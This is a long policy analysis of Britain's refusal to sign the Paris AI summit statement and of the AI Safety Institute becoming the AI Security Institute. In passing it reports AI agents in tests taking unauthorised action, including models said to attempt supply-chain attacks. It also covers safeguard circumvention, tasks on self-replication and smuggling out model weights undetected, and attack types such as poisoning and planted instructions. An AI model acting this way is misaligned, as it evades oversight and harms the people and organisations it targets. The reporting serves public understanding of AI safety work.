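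Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, was similarly harsh in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. Ó hÉigeartaigh called the leaked version a "vague, fluffy document" without firm commitments, and thought it barely alluded to Bletchley's aims. Herbie Bradley, who had worked at the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that it contained nothing concrete about technical research or government testing of AI systems, the kind of work the institute did.

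These judgments are compatible, because a text can contain nothing unacceptable to a British minister, which is what Birtwistle was checking for, and still contain nothing that would make AI safer, which is what Russell and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted from it. Birtwistle's own institute was also critical of the text. The day before France published it, UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration 'not strong enough' says Lovelace Institute* (2025) reported the institute's warning that the summit lacked the safety commitments of earlier ones.

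Critics other than those worried about catastrophe also found the declaration empty. In *'Devoid of any meaning'*, Davies (2025) interviewed several experts who had attended the summit. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, thought the statement did not deal adequately with "real-world risks and harms". Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique thought words like "sustainable" and "inclusive" meant nothing unless the signatories shared an understanding of them. She attributed the weakness to the number of countries involved, since a text that many governments draft together tends to be limited to what all of them can accept. She did welcome the declaration's work on AI's energy use.

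In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats, even though they considered the summit a missed opportunity for governance. A government with their priorities could have seen the lack of a paragraph on loss of control as an improvement. Whether the gaps in the text are faults depends on what a summit statement is for. Britain's official view, at least since 2023, was that these summits existed largely to deal with the dangers that the Paris declaration left out.

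### Why a gap is a weak reason to refuse

A government can sign a statement that omits a subject and still pursue that subject in another forum, raise it at the next summit, or publish its own note the same day. Italy recorded a reservation and signed. If a statement contains something the government objects to, however, signing counts as agreement, and other governments can quote it back later. Diplomats therefore have good reason to refuse such a text, and usually less reason to refuse one that only leaves something out. Of the 28 countries that agreed the Bletchley Declaration, 22 also signed in Paris, so they either did not mind the gaps or did not think signing would make them worse.

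An omission can matter more when a new text replaces a better one. Each summit statement publicly records what the participants still agree on, and a government that had signed in Seoul might fear that signing in Paris would help to sideline the work on thresholds. *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, a long critical commentary by thezvi, called the leaked statement "actively worse than nothing", partly because it ignored earlier commitments. Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Davies that words without substance were "a step backwards".

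This is probably the best case for Britain's refusal on the text alone. It would explain why a country could agree with nearly every sentence and still not sign, and it suits Britain, which started the summit series. But the government did not make this argument. Ministers did not accuse France of abandoning what was agreed in Seoul, and did not mention thresholds or the safety report when they gave their reasons.

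Tegmark went further and said that the weakness of the text "led countries not to sign". This explanation is doubtful. It does not easily fit the United States, which had wanted no reference to existential risk, according to a Times report that Ó hÉigeartaigh cites. It is possible for Britain, but Tegmark offered no evidence beyond the text itself. Meyer also thought the statement thin, but still found Britain's decision not to sign hard to explain and suspected that the statement's supposed defects were not the main reason.

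Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against combining extreme risks with inclusion, innovation and everyday harms in one process at later summits, because he thought the result would be confused and watered down. He wanted separate channels for security, with close involvement from technical and security experts. If he is right, a document meant for dozens of states, a consumer group and a university was never likely to deal seriously with the "harder questions" in Britain's security complaint. That would be a good reason for Britain to work on them elsewhere, but it could have done so after signing.

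### Passages that Britain might have disliked

The UK may have objected to more than the gaps in the declaration, since Clark also spoke of disagreement with parts of the text. The possible points of disagreement below are inferences from the wording and from known British concerns.

The emphasis on open models is the part of the declaration most likely to have concerned the UK on security grounds. In paragraph 1 the signatories describe their "solutions" as "focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks". An open model here is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download it, run it privately and alter it. This makes AI cheaper and easier to study, and reduces dependence on a few companies. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous.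 The scope paper for Bletchley had warned that powerful models could become available to many people, "including those who might wish us harm".

If British security officials read the Paris text closely, they may well have had concerns about that phrase. But it leaves room for national rules, since the models have to comply with each country's framework. The government could also have asked for a few cautionary words to be added, and a dispute over this phrase alone seems unlikely to have kept Britain from signing.

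Britain may also have objected to the UN's role. Paragraph 4 places the future of AI governance largely in UN bodies, where every member state has a voice, and calls on participants to align their existing efforts with each other. Britain has more influence in smaller groups such as the G7 and among the national institutes that test AI models. Officials might have worried that the phrase "avoiding duplication" would later be used to argue against those groups. Paragraph 6 also lists the World AI Conference, which China hosts in Shanghai, as an upcoming event. But Britain had already accepted the UN's Global Digital Compact, and four other backers of the Seoul Declaration, Canada, Japan, Australia and South Korea, signed the Paris text despite belonging to some of the same small groups.

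Downing Street also mentioned "opportunity" that day, and the most obvious passage on that subject is the one on innovation, where the signatories want to make innovation thrive while "avoiding market concentration". A government trying to attract the largest American AI companies might have found this unhelpful. But it has little to do with security or clarity about governance, so if Britain wanted to change this sentence, nobody could have learned that from the two reasons it gave.

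## What Britain signed instead, before and since

If vague wording on global governance and too little on national security were enough to keep Britain from signing the Paris statement, it should have refused other texts with the same faults. A rough test is to look for those faults in the agreements Britain joined at the AI Action Summit itself, the international AI treaty it had signed five months earlier, and the next summit's declaration, which it endorsed a year later.

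### What Britain joined in Paris

British ministers mentioned agreements on sustainability, cybersecurity and the workforce, but did not give their titles. According to a French Treasury newsletter on British technology policy, Britain joined the Coalition for Sustainable AI and a network of observatories on AI and work, approved a joint analysis of AI's cybersecurity risks, and signed a declaration on AI and gender.

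The newsletter also contains a French explanation of the refusal, which attributes the missing signature to "divergences" over global AI governance, a lack of guarantees on security, and national interest. "Divergences" suggests that governments disagreed about governance, not only that the text was unclear. This is closer to Feryal Clark's account of a failed negotiation than to the No 10 statement. Clark was in Paris with Peter Kyle and met the French minister for AI, Clara Chappaz, so she may have known about the talks at first hand. But the French sentence also covers the United States, and "divergences" may describe American objections better than British ones.

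The sustainability agreement is the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which France launched with the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union. The French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) counted 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and ten countries. Digital Policy Alert's *Norway declaration to join coalition for sustainable AI* (2025) lists eleven countries, including Britain but not the United States.

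Everyone who joins the Coalition for Sustainable AI endorses a one-page "Shared Vision". The Shared Vision calls for common methods of measuring AI's environmental effects, studies that cover everything from mining to electronic waste, and ways for companies to report the footprint of their products. It does not specify who should write the methods, or by when. According to the coalition's presentation, governments are "supporters" with no binding commitments, and they do not endorse the individual projects on the coalition's list. A government joins by filling in an online form or emailing a French ministry, and its logo then goes on the website, so joining is less formal than signing an agreement. The Shared Vision includes the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", so Britain evidently did not object to those words or, at least on the environment, to vague wording about who should do what.

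The cybersecurity agreement is a technical paper, *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), from France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. Agencies from 18 other countries co-signed it, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, but no American agency did. ANSSI published the paper on 7 February. On 11 February, No 10 told reporters that Britain had signed an agreement on cybersecurity that day.

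The agencies describe three kinds of attack that are specific to AI. Poisoning alters the training data or the model so that the model misbehaves, extraction recovers confidential data from the model, and evasion alters the input to fool the model. They also describe several scenarios, such as an attacker tampering with a software library that many AI developers use, or planting malicious instructions in material that a chatbot will read. They advise organisations to have people check important actions, map their suppliers and limit the connections between AI and other systems. They advise governments to support research and certification, and to encourage cybersecurity agencies to work with AI safety institutes.

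This paper is much more practical than the Paris statement, and it builds on guidelines that Britain's NCSC and its American counterpart released in November 2023. But it addresses only a small part of Britain's security complaint, because it is mainly about protecting AI systems from attackers, whereas No 10 had complained about the threat that AI poses to national security. The agencies acknowledge that AI already helps attackers with phishing and malicious code, and that it could make large-scale attacks cheap, but they leave AI-enhanced tools to other work. The paper does not cover biological weapons or loss of control over AI.

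Britain's signing of this paper is consistent with the second reason, since a government that wanted detailed security work would naturally have signed it. The paper also makes the refusal a little harder to understand, because it shows that the summit did produce some of that work, though not in the leaders' text.

The agreement on work is probably the Collaborative Network of AI Observatories on the Future of Work. The OECD's *AI Work labs* (2026) describes it as a voluntary platform on which publicly funded observatories, companies and non-profit organisations share knowledge and align their methods. They study how AI affects work, including algorithmic management, the use of software to assign and supervise tasks. The French Treasury lists the United Kingdom as a participant without naming a British body. DSIT is the most likely one, since the programme for a conference on 10 February,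 the French Ministry of Labour's *L'IA et l'avenir du travail* (2025), lists a DSIT official presenting an international survey of workers. The summit also produced a pledge on trustworthy AI at work, but that came from a group of companies.

No 10's statement and Baroness Twycross's letter both left out Britain's agreement to join a research network on work, perhaps because joining a network is not really signing anything. The agreement is still awkward for the government, because the Paris statement, which Britain refused to sign, announces the network as one of its three projects. Britain's objection must therefore have concerned other parts of the statement, which fits the government's emphasis on governance and security.

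Ministers also did not mention the declaration on gender when they explained the refusal. It came from the Global Partnership for Action on Gender-Based Online Harassment and Abuse, an intergovernmental group. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says the declaration called for gender to be an integral part of the summit. Because Britain joined that declaration, the reference to gender equality in the Paris statement is unlikely to have put it off. Australia also joined the gender declaration and the work network, but it signed the leaders' statement as well.

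Another Paris declaration dealt with human control of weapons that use AI, a subject the civil-use footnote excluded from the leaders' text. It is unclear whether Britain joined. The French Treasury's newsletter does not mention the declaration, but it gives only examples of what Britain joined. No British minister is known to have given a reason for signing or not signing.

### The Council of Europe convention

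Britain signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 5 September 2024, two months after Labour took office. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The United States also signed the convention. Unlike a summit statement, it is a treaty, and once in force it binds the countries that ratify it. They must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, respect principles such as transparency and non-discrimination when they use AI. They must also assess risks and give people a way to challenge decisions. A conference of the member countries oversees the convention.

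Britain signed the convention five months before it declined to sign the Paris statement. That signature fits its first reason for declining, that the statement was not clear enough about governance, because the convention is much clearer. It seems at first to contradict the second reason, that the statement neglected national security, because the convention excludes national security and defence.

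That comparison is a bit unfair to Britain. A treaty that excludes national security exempts intelligence agencies and armed forces from its legal duties. A summit statement creates no legal duties, so leaving security out of it has no such effect. A government can therefore want security kept out of a human rights treaty and still want leaders to discuss it at a summit.

Britain has been slow to ratify the convention. In February 2026 the Conservative MP Sir Desmond Swayne told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that none of the other signatories had ratified it either, and asked what was stopping Britain. Kanishka Narayan, then the junior minister for AI, saw "no significant obstacles" but said the work required was extensive. He left open whether Britain would have to extend its rules to private companies in general.

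Lord Clement-Jones raised ratification of the convention in the Lords on 23 June, quoting the government's own statement that ratifying would mean enhancing existing laws. He also asked whether it was time to champion binding international obligations on AI. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a DSIT minister, gave no date for ratification. According to Hansard, she said the convention "is flexible and does not create new human rights obligations", and that it suited Britain's practice of regulating AI sector by sector. Her description is hard to reconcile with the statement Clement-Jones had quoted.

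Britain had still not ratified the convention more than 21 months after signing it. The convention was the clearest international agreement on AI that Britain had signed, yet Lloyd praised it for leaving Britain so much discretion. This suggests that practical clarity on governance was less of a priority than the government implied when it explained why it did not sign in Paris. Lloyd's answer does not prove that ministers had lost interest, because ministers often play down the demands of treaties they have yet to implement.

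### The New Delhi declaration

The best test of the two reasons came a year after Paris, when India hosted the next summit in the series, the AI Impact Summit. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists Britain and the United States among 92 countries and organisations that endorsed the summit's declaration, along with China, Russia and Iran. An earlier list of 89, in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), already included Britain and the United States. The British trade association techUK (2026) also reported that Britain had endorsed the declaration.

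The New Delhi declaration offers less on global governance than the Paris statement and does not use the word "governance". The participants promise to "work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, while respecting national sovereignty. They also take note of various platforms, principles and guides, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times. The declaration does not mention the UN, name existing institutions to take the lead, or set any dates. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it.

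The text is slightly more explicit about security than the Paris declaration. Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", the participants recognise "the importance of security in AI systems" and say that a better understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. They also recognise the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practices. But the text does not mention national security, cyber-attacks, biological weapons or loss of control, and it does not use the words "risk" or "safety", both of which appear in the Paris declaration.

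British officials probably had time to ask for more. A revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), reached EU delegations on 10 February, nine days before the date on the final text. It already contained the whole security passage and almost all the other final wording. If British officials received the draft at about the same time, they knew it did not deal with the "harder questions" Britain had raised a year earlier.

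No minister is known to have explained why Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration after refusing to sign the one in Paris. Before the summit, David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, spoke of "baking in robust and fair safety standards that protect us all", according to ThePrint, an Indian news site. The declaration contains no such standards. The government also had other aims for the summit. DSIT's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* (2026), a press release of 16 February, promoted British support for making AI accessible in 40 African languages and for a computing hub at the University of Cape Town.

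Narayan came closest to an explanation when the human rights committee asked whether Britain was still leading the international conversation on AI. He said the summits had moved from "abstract, very long-term questions" towards people's daily experience of AI, and called this "a very helpful shift". He described the talks at Bletchley as "a very insular, elite conversation". Narayan did not dismiss extreme risks. He had helped launch the new International AI Safety Report in India with Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads it. But he was pleased with the summits' new direction, so he was unlikely to refuse to sign a declaration for reflecting it.

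The government could defend its first reason by pointing out that the two declarations had different aims. The Paris declaration addressed global governance but left it muddled, while the New Delhi declaration did not address it at all. A government might reasonably object more to a confused treatment than to none. This defence does not work for the second reason, because both declarations contain so little about threats to national security.

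The Indian hosts' omissions may explain some of the difference. The New Delhi declaration has no warning about market concentration, no reference to a Chinese AI conference and no commitment to UN bodies, and it supports open-source applications "where appropriate". Each change removes or softens something Britain might have disliked in the Paris declaration, which fits Clark's account. But the United States also found the New Delhi declaration acceptable, so the same evidence fits the theory that Britain was following Washington.

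### The UN dialogue in Geneva

In April 2026 the OECD expected the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, one of the two bodies named in the Paris statement, to hold its first meeting that July. In the Lords on 23 June, the Bishop of Leicester asked whether, at the Geneva meeting, the government was pressing for common standards that would let people tell real content from synthetic.

Lloyd did not promise to press for anything in particular, but hoped for global standards based on the British approach and said that Britain would share its best practice through "these kinds of dialogues, including with the UN". Lloyd's opening answer had also listed the UN, after the summit series and the G7, among the forums in which Britain worked. It is unclear what British delegates argued for in Geneva. Still, ministers were treating the dialogue as useful, so opposition to it is one of the less likely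 explanations for Britain's refusal to sign in Paris.

### Britain's signatures compared

The table sets the Paris statement beside five texts that Britain did sign or join.

| Text | Date | Governance commitments | Security content | UK signature | US signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Cooperate through existing forums and meet again | Cybersecurity, biotechnology, loss of control | Yes | Yes |
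| Council of Europe convention | September 2024 | Legal duties for countries that ratify, with a conference to oversee them | Excludes national security | Yes, but not ratified by June 2026 | Yes |
| ANSSI risk analysis | February 2025 | None, only advice | Attacks on AI systems | Yes, by the NCSC | No |
| Coalition for Sustainable AI | February 2025 | Non-binding aims on measurement and reporting | None | Yes | No |
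| Paris statement | February 2025 | Start two UN bodies and avoid duplication | General words such as "secure"; false information | No | No |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | None, only voluntary initiatives | General support for security in AI systems | Yes | Yes |

In 2026 Britain endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that was weaker on governance than the Paris statement and hardly better on national security, so it did not apply its two reasons as a general standard. They may still have been sincere in February 2025. But either the government cared less about them by 2026, or something else also contributed to its refusal in Paris.

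Britain refused only one of the six texts, which is too little evidence to tell which of these explanations is right, especially as the texts differ so much in kind. A technical agency can co-sign a cybersecurity paper without the prime minister having to consider the diplomatic effects, and joining the sustainability coalition required little more than filling in a form. Only the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations are really alike, and a Conservative government agreed the Bletchley one.

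Between Paris and New Delhi, Liz Kendall had also replaced Kyle as technology secretary, and Narayan had taken over the AI brief from Clark. A second refusal would have left Britain more isolated, because the United States, China and the whole G7 signed in New Delhi. Britain's signature there is therefore better evidence of what it would accept in 2026 than of what it had wanted in Paris.

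## The renaming of the AI Safety Institute

Three days after refusing to sign the Paris statement, the British government announced that its best-known AI body, the AI Safety Institute, would become the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle announced the change on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. His speech gave the most detailed list by any minister that month of the dangers AI poses to national security, a subject on which the government had just judged the Paris text inadequate. The new name also led some observers to suspect that Britain was adjusting to the new administration in Washington.

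### What Kyle announced in Munich

Axios, an American news site, reported the new name before Kyle spoke, citing unnamed sources. Its report also included Vance's remark in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Kyle sent the site a statement calling AI "a technology we need to supercharge, not suppress".

Besides the new name, the main change was the addition of a criminal misuse team to the institute. According to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the team would study crime and security problems with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. One of its first subjects would be the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images.

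Kyle also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Only the part about origin was new. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which set out the institute's purpose, already included plans to examine open-source systems as well as restricted ones. The instruction was probably aimed mostly at Chinese models, since Kyle had opened the speech with a reference to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose latest model had surprised the industry a few weeks earlier, and he praised American companies for taking security seriously.

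Other parts of the announcement deepened existing work. The institute would assess the risks of frontier AI with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, and would build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre. The press release presented the defence partnership as a plan, but ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, that the institute's scientists "collaborate closely" with the laboratory and would "continue" to work with partners across government.

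"The work of the AI Security Institute won't change", Kyle said in the press release, but in the same sentence he promised a "renewed focus". According to the release, the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

The government at first presented the new focus on security as a change, but soon described it as continuity. On 14 February it said that protecting national security and preventing crime would "become founding principles" of Britain's approach to AI "from today". On 24 February it said in its written statement to Parliament, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), that national security would "continue to be a driving principle" and that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". Kyle told Onwurah that his department would deal with bias outside the institute, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funded ways to reduce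 discrimination by AI systems, and through its work to check that organisations adopt AI responsibly.

### Kyle's list of dangers

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the institute was researching whether AI could help people develop chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyber-attacks, and how it "could undermine human control". He said the institute had found that the capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly improved over 18 months, and that in 2024 models had for the first time performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions. The institute had also got round the safeguards against misuse in every model it tested.

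Kyle gave examples of harm that had already happened, including state-sponsored hackers who used AI to write malicious code, and thieves who stole $25 million after impersonating bank officials on a live video call. He also expected new risks from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human instruction. He cited the International AI Safety Report on loss of control, and said that losing oversight of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and had to be avoided "at all costs".

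This list is a plausible explanation of what the "harder questions around national security" were. If British negotiators went to Paris with a list like this, they had good grounds for finding the text thin. But Kyle did not say that they did. He was speaking about AI and security to an audience that cared about both, yet he did not mention the Paris statement or explain why Britain had refused to sign it. The press release mentioned the summit only as an event that had ended a few days earlier.

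The speech does less to explain Britain's other reason, global governance. Kyle came closest to the subject when he said that success depended on "the democratic world rallying together to maintain our leadership in AI". Signing a declaration that China had also signed would be an odd way to pursue that aim, but Britain backed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations alongside China, so the remark probably reflects the audience in Munich more than the negotiations in Paris.

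The press release leaves out loss of control. In the letter and the written statement, Kyle acknowledged that risks might come "from the models themselves" but dropped the warning of catastrophe. These omissions misled some of the trade press. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* said that the institute would stop focusing on "the risks of AI" in favour of cybersecurity and crime, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* reported that it would now be dedicated to countering AI cyber threats.

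### Continuity, Washington or defence

Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the institute since its launch, thought the new name better described the work it was already doing. The institute's focus "from the start has been on security", he said in the press release. As chair, Hogarth was unlikely to say that a minister had redirected the organisation, but one critic without a stake in the institute also saw little change. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Bhatti complained that the government was "doubling down" on narrow AI risk when it could have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using the technology.

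Others thought the new name was aimed at an American audience. Computing connected the renaming with the refusal to sign in Paris and took both as hints that Britain, like the United States, would rely on innovation without much regulation. Infosecurity Magazine called the refusal the first indication of a change in British strategy.

The government's disclaimer about freedom of speech is the best evidence for this view. DSIT's 2023 plans for the institute included tests for bias and disinformation, but policing speech was never among its tasks, so a British audience hardly needed the disclaimer. American Republicans, however, had long complained that work on AI safety and disinformation was a cover for censorship. Vance spoke at the same conference on the same day and accused European governments, including Britain's, of letting free speech decline. Kyle's assurance that testing was "not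 a barrier to market access" would have pleased the same Republicans.

However, Vance's speech in Paris cannot have prompted the whole package. The British announcement included a Home Office partnership, a defence partnership and an agreement with Anthropic on using its AI in public services, which was too much to arrange in the three days after the speech. Officials must have been preparing most of it before the summit opened, though they could have added the new name late. They could also have planned the package with Trump in mind, since he had been back in office since 20 January. But Kyle also warned about losing control of AI, which was unlikely to please Vance, so if Kyle's speech was a signal to Washington, it was a mixed one.

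A third interpretation came from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the social effects of AI. She thought the partnership with the defence laboratory meant that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence and national security. She considered this dangerous in itself, because such models have security weaknesses and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data they were trained on. Khlaaf welcomed signs that the renamed institute might investigate these problems, but warned that superficial testing could give the systems a "clean chit" before they were ready. She wanted evaluators to be insulated from industry partnerships.

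That was a fair worry on a day when the government announced a new partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. The partnership belonged to the Sovereign AI unit rather than the institute, but both were in Kyle's department.

The sharpest British criticism was about bias. In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned" to see any attention to it cut from the institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said it was unclear whether anyone still planned to deal with such risks. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the announcement "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". If bias had never been part of the institute's work, as Kyle's written statement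 implied, both critics were objecting to a cut that had not happened.

### Bias in the institute's earlier programme

The institute's original remit included bias. When Rishi Sunak's government launched the institute, it promised to explore risks from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The founding paper listed societal impacts as one of four priorities for testing, with biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy and effects on democracy as examples. In the same paper, DSIT wrote that "Both AI safety and security are in scope".

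The AI Safety Institute (2024) also did some of this work, reporting two studies of bias in a description of its approach to testing. The first repeated an earlier experiment on image generators, using a newer and wider range of models. The pictures had improved, but the stereotypes remained. When prompted for "a poor white person", some models still produced mostly non-white faces.

For the second study, researchers invented profiles of teenagers with different interests, hobbies and personalities, and had a language model act as a friend giving career advice. They then changed only the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%. The researchers chose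 career advice because differences in it could plausibly affect what someone earns.

But these studies were a small part of the programme, and the institute was already moving on from them. It planned to build on the bias work by concentrating on the psychological effects of AI and its effects on what people believe. Its other early studies examined whether models could help novices with cyber-attacks, how easily users could break safeguards, and whether AI agents would deceive the people they worked for. In May 2024, under its old name and the previous government, the institute published its first technical results on leading models, which covered cyber, chemistry, biology, agents and safeguards.

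The table compares the institute's plans before and after the change of name.

| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | Testing plans, February 2024 | Research agenda, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber-attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other crime | Not a separate subject | Not a separate subject | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
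| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Yes, with two studies | Not among the six risk areas |

Kyle's phrase "always focussed on" is therefore wrong about the institute's original remit, though it roughly fits what the institute had been testing since the spring of 2024. Hogarth was more accurate than the critics about where most of the effort went. Birtwistle was right that the government had dropped something it had committed to.

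### The institute's record in 2025 and 2026

The AI Security Institute published *Our Research Agenda*, its first full statement of plans under the new name, in May 2025. The agenda lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science (mainly chemistry and biology), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The last two are largely what remained of the old work on societal impacts. The institute still used the word "safety", describing itself as the largest government team in the world working on "AI safety and security".

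The AI Security Institute also continued its work on society. Its blog lists a September 2025 study of whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, and large experiments on how AI persuades people, which appeared in *Science* that December. In 2026 the institute published work on models that flatter their users and a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity at work. None of the titles listed since the renaming is about bias.

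The criminal misuse team developed slowly. By the time of the research agenda, the institute and its government partners had written questions asking for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from a company without alerting the auditors. Researchers reworded the questions many times, put them to a range of models, and had another model grade each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The test covered only single written exchanges. In mid-2025 the institute was still recruiting for the team, according to its *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* Work on AI-generated abuse images followed in December, and a method for measuring how much models help with fraud followed in early 2026.

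The institute also acted on Kyle's instruction to test foreign models. He had said in Munich that Britain could not discuss such tests publicly, but by July 2026 the institute was publishing some of the results. It found that recent open models, including China's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, open models had trailed closed ones by six to ten months.

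#### Loss of control

The institute's work on loss of control grew, which suggests that the new name did not mean a retreat from that risk. By 2025 it had built 50 tasks to measure whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet without human help. One task requires the system to smuggle out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without another model detecting it.

The institute has two teams working on the problem, according to a House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026. The control team designs ways to stop AI systems from undermining human oversight, for example by having one AI flag suspicious behaviour for people to check. The alignment team funds research into making systems behave as people intend. In May 2025 it said, "No known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches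 people at most intellectual work.

The grants followed the same division. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* invited projects on stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and on designing systems that do not attempt them. Funding this work suggests that the institute had not narrowed its focus to hacking and fraud. By February 2026 the fund, which other organisations also support, had reached £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects.

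In 2026, during one of the institute's routine cyber tests, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. One of the models, Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the real target depends on. In September, Narayan told Parliament about agents that had gone beyond what their operators intended, and listed the institute alongside OpenAI and Anthropic (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). He also reported the institute's finding that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

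At the end of November, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), briefed Burnham on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence these techniques would work for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The next day, Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs. In the transcript that the Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026) published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister thanks Sunak for setting up "the AI Security Institute", although the institute did not have that name when Sunak was in office.

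The Prime Minister's Office announced that Burnham wanted the institute to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and that he was offering its expertise to other countries. The institute, which Britain had renamed in the same week it asked for "practical clarity" on governance, was now supposed to help provide that clarity.

#### Money, staff and legal status

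The institute had about two dozen researchers in February 2024. By June 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, according to the AI Security Institute's own website. In October 2026 the government promised it an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This spending suggests that ministers did not regard AI safety as an embarrassment.

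Its legal position did not improve in the same way. A year after the government promised to make the institute a statutory body, the House of Lords Library found that ministers had not published any AI safety legislation, and no later law on the institute's status is known. The institute remains part of a government department, which is why Kyle could change its name and disown part of its remit in a speech. It also cannot make companies hand over their models. The government was still appealing to them in October 2026, when Narayan said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system".

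The record is least useful for judging Khlaaf's concern about defence. The concern has some support, since the institute's interim director in mid-2026, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, and the research agenda lists the defence laboratory as a partner. The published work, however, is overwhelmingly about commercial models, and much of it is unflattering to the companies that make them. In September 2026, for example, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But the institute keeps its work on dual-use science out of the research agenda and says it cannot publish the full scope of its research. Any testing of AI for military use would probably be secret, so its absence from the blog is very weak evidence that none takes place.

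### The renaming of the American institute

The United States renamed its AI Safety Institute nearly four months after Britain did. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that national security had been used as an excuse for regulation and censorship. The renamed centre would be industry's main contact in the government for testing AI models, and would resist what the administration saw as burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

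Britain renamed its institute first, so it cannot have copied this name, but it could have seen the change coming. Members of Congress had wanted to drop the word "safety" from the name before Trump returned to office. Axios reported that a bipartisan bill from Representative Jay Obernolte to establish a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability" had passed its committee in 2024.

Both governments dropped "Safety" from the name but kept testing whether models could help with cyber-attacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Britain chose "Security", which still refers to a danger, and the United States chose "Standards and Innovation", which suggests a service to industry. Kyle presented testing as a way to build the trust that businesses need before they adopt AI. Lutnick presented the new centre partly as relief from rules. The American announcement gave no prominence to loss of control,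 which Kyle had called potentially catastrophic.

The international network that links these institutes also dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. But Australia has an AI Safety Institute, and Britain signed an agreement with it in May 2026.

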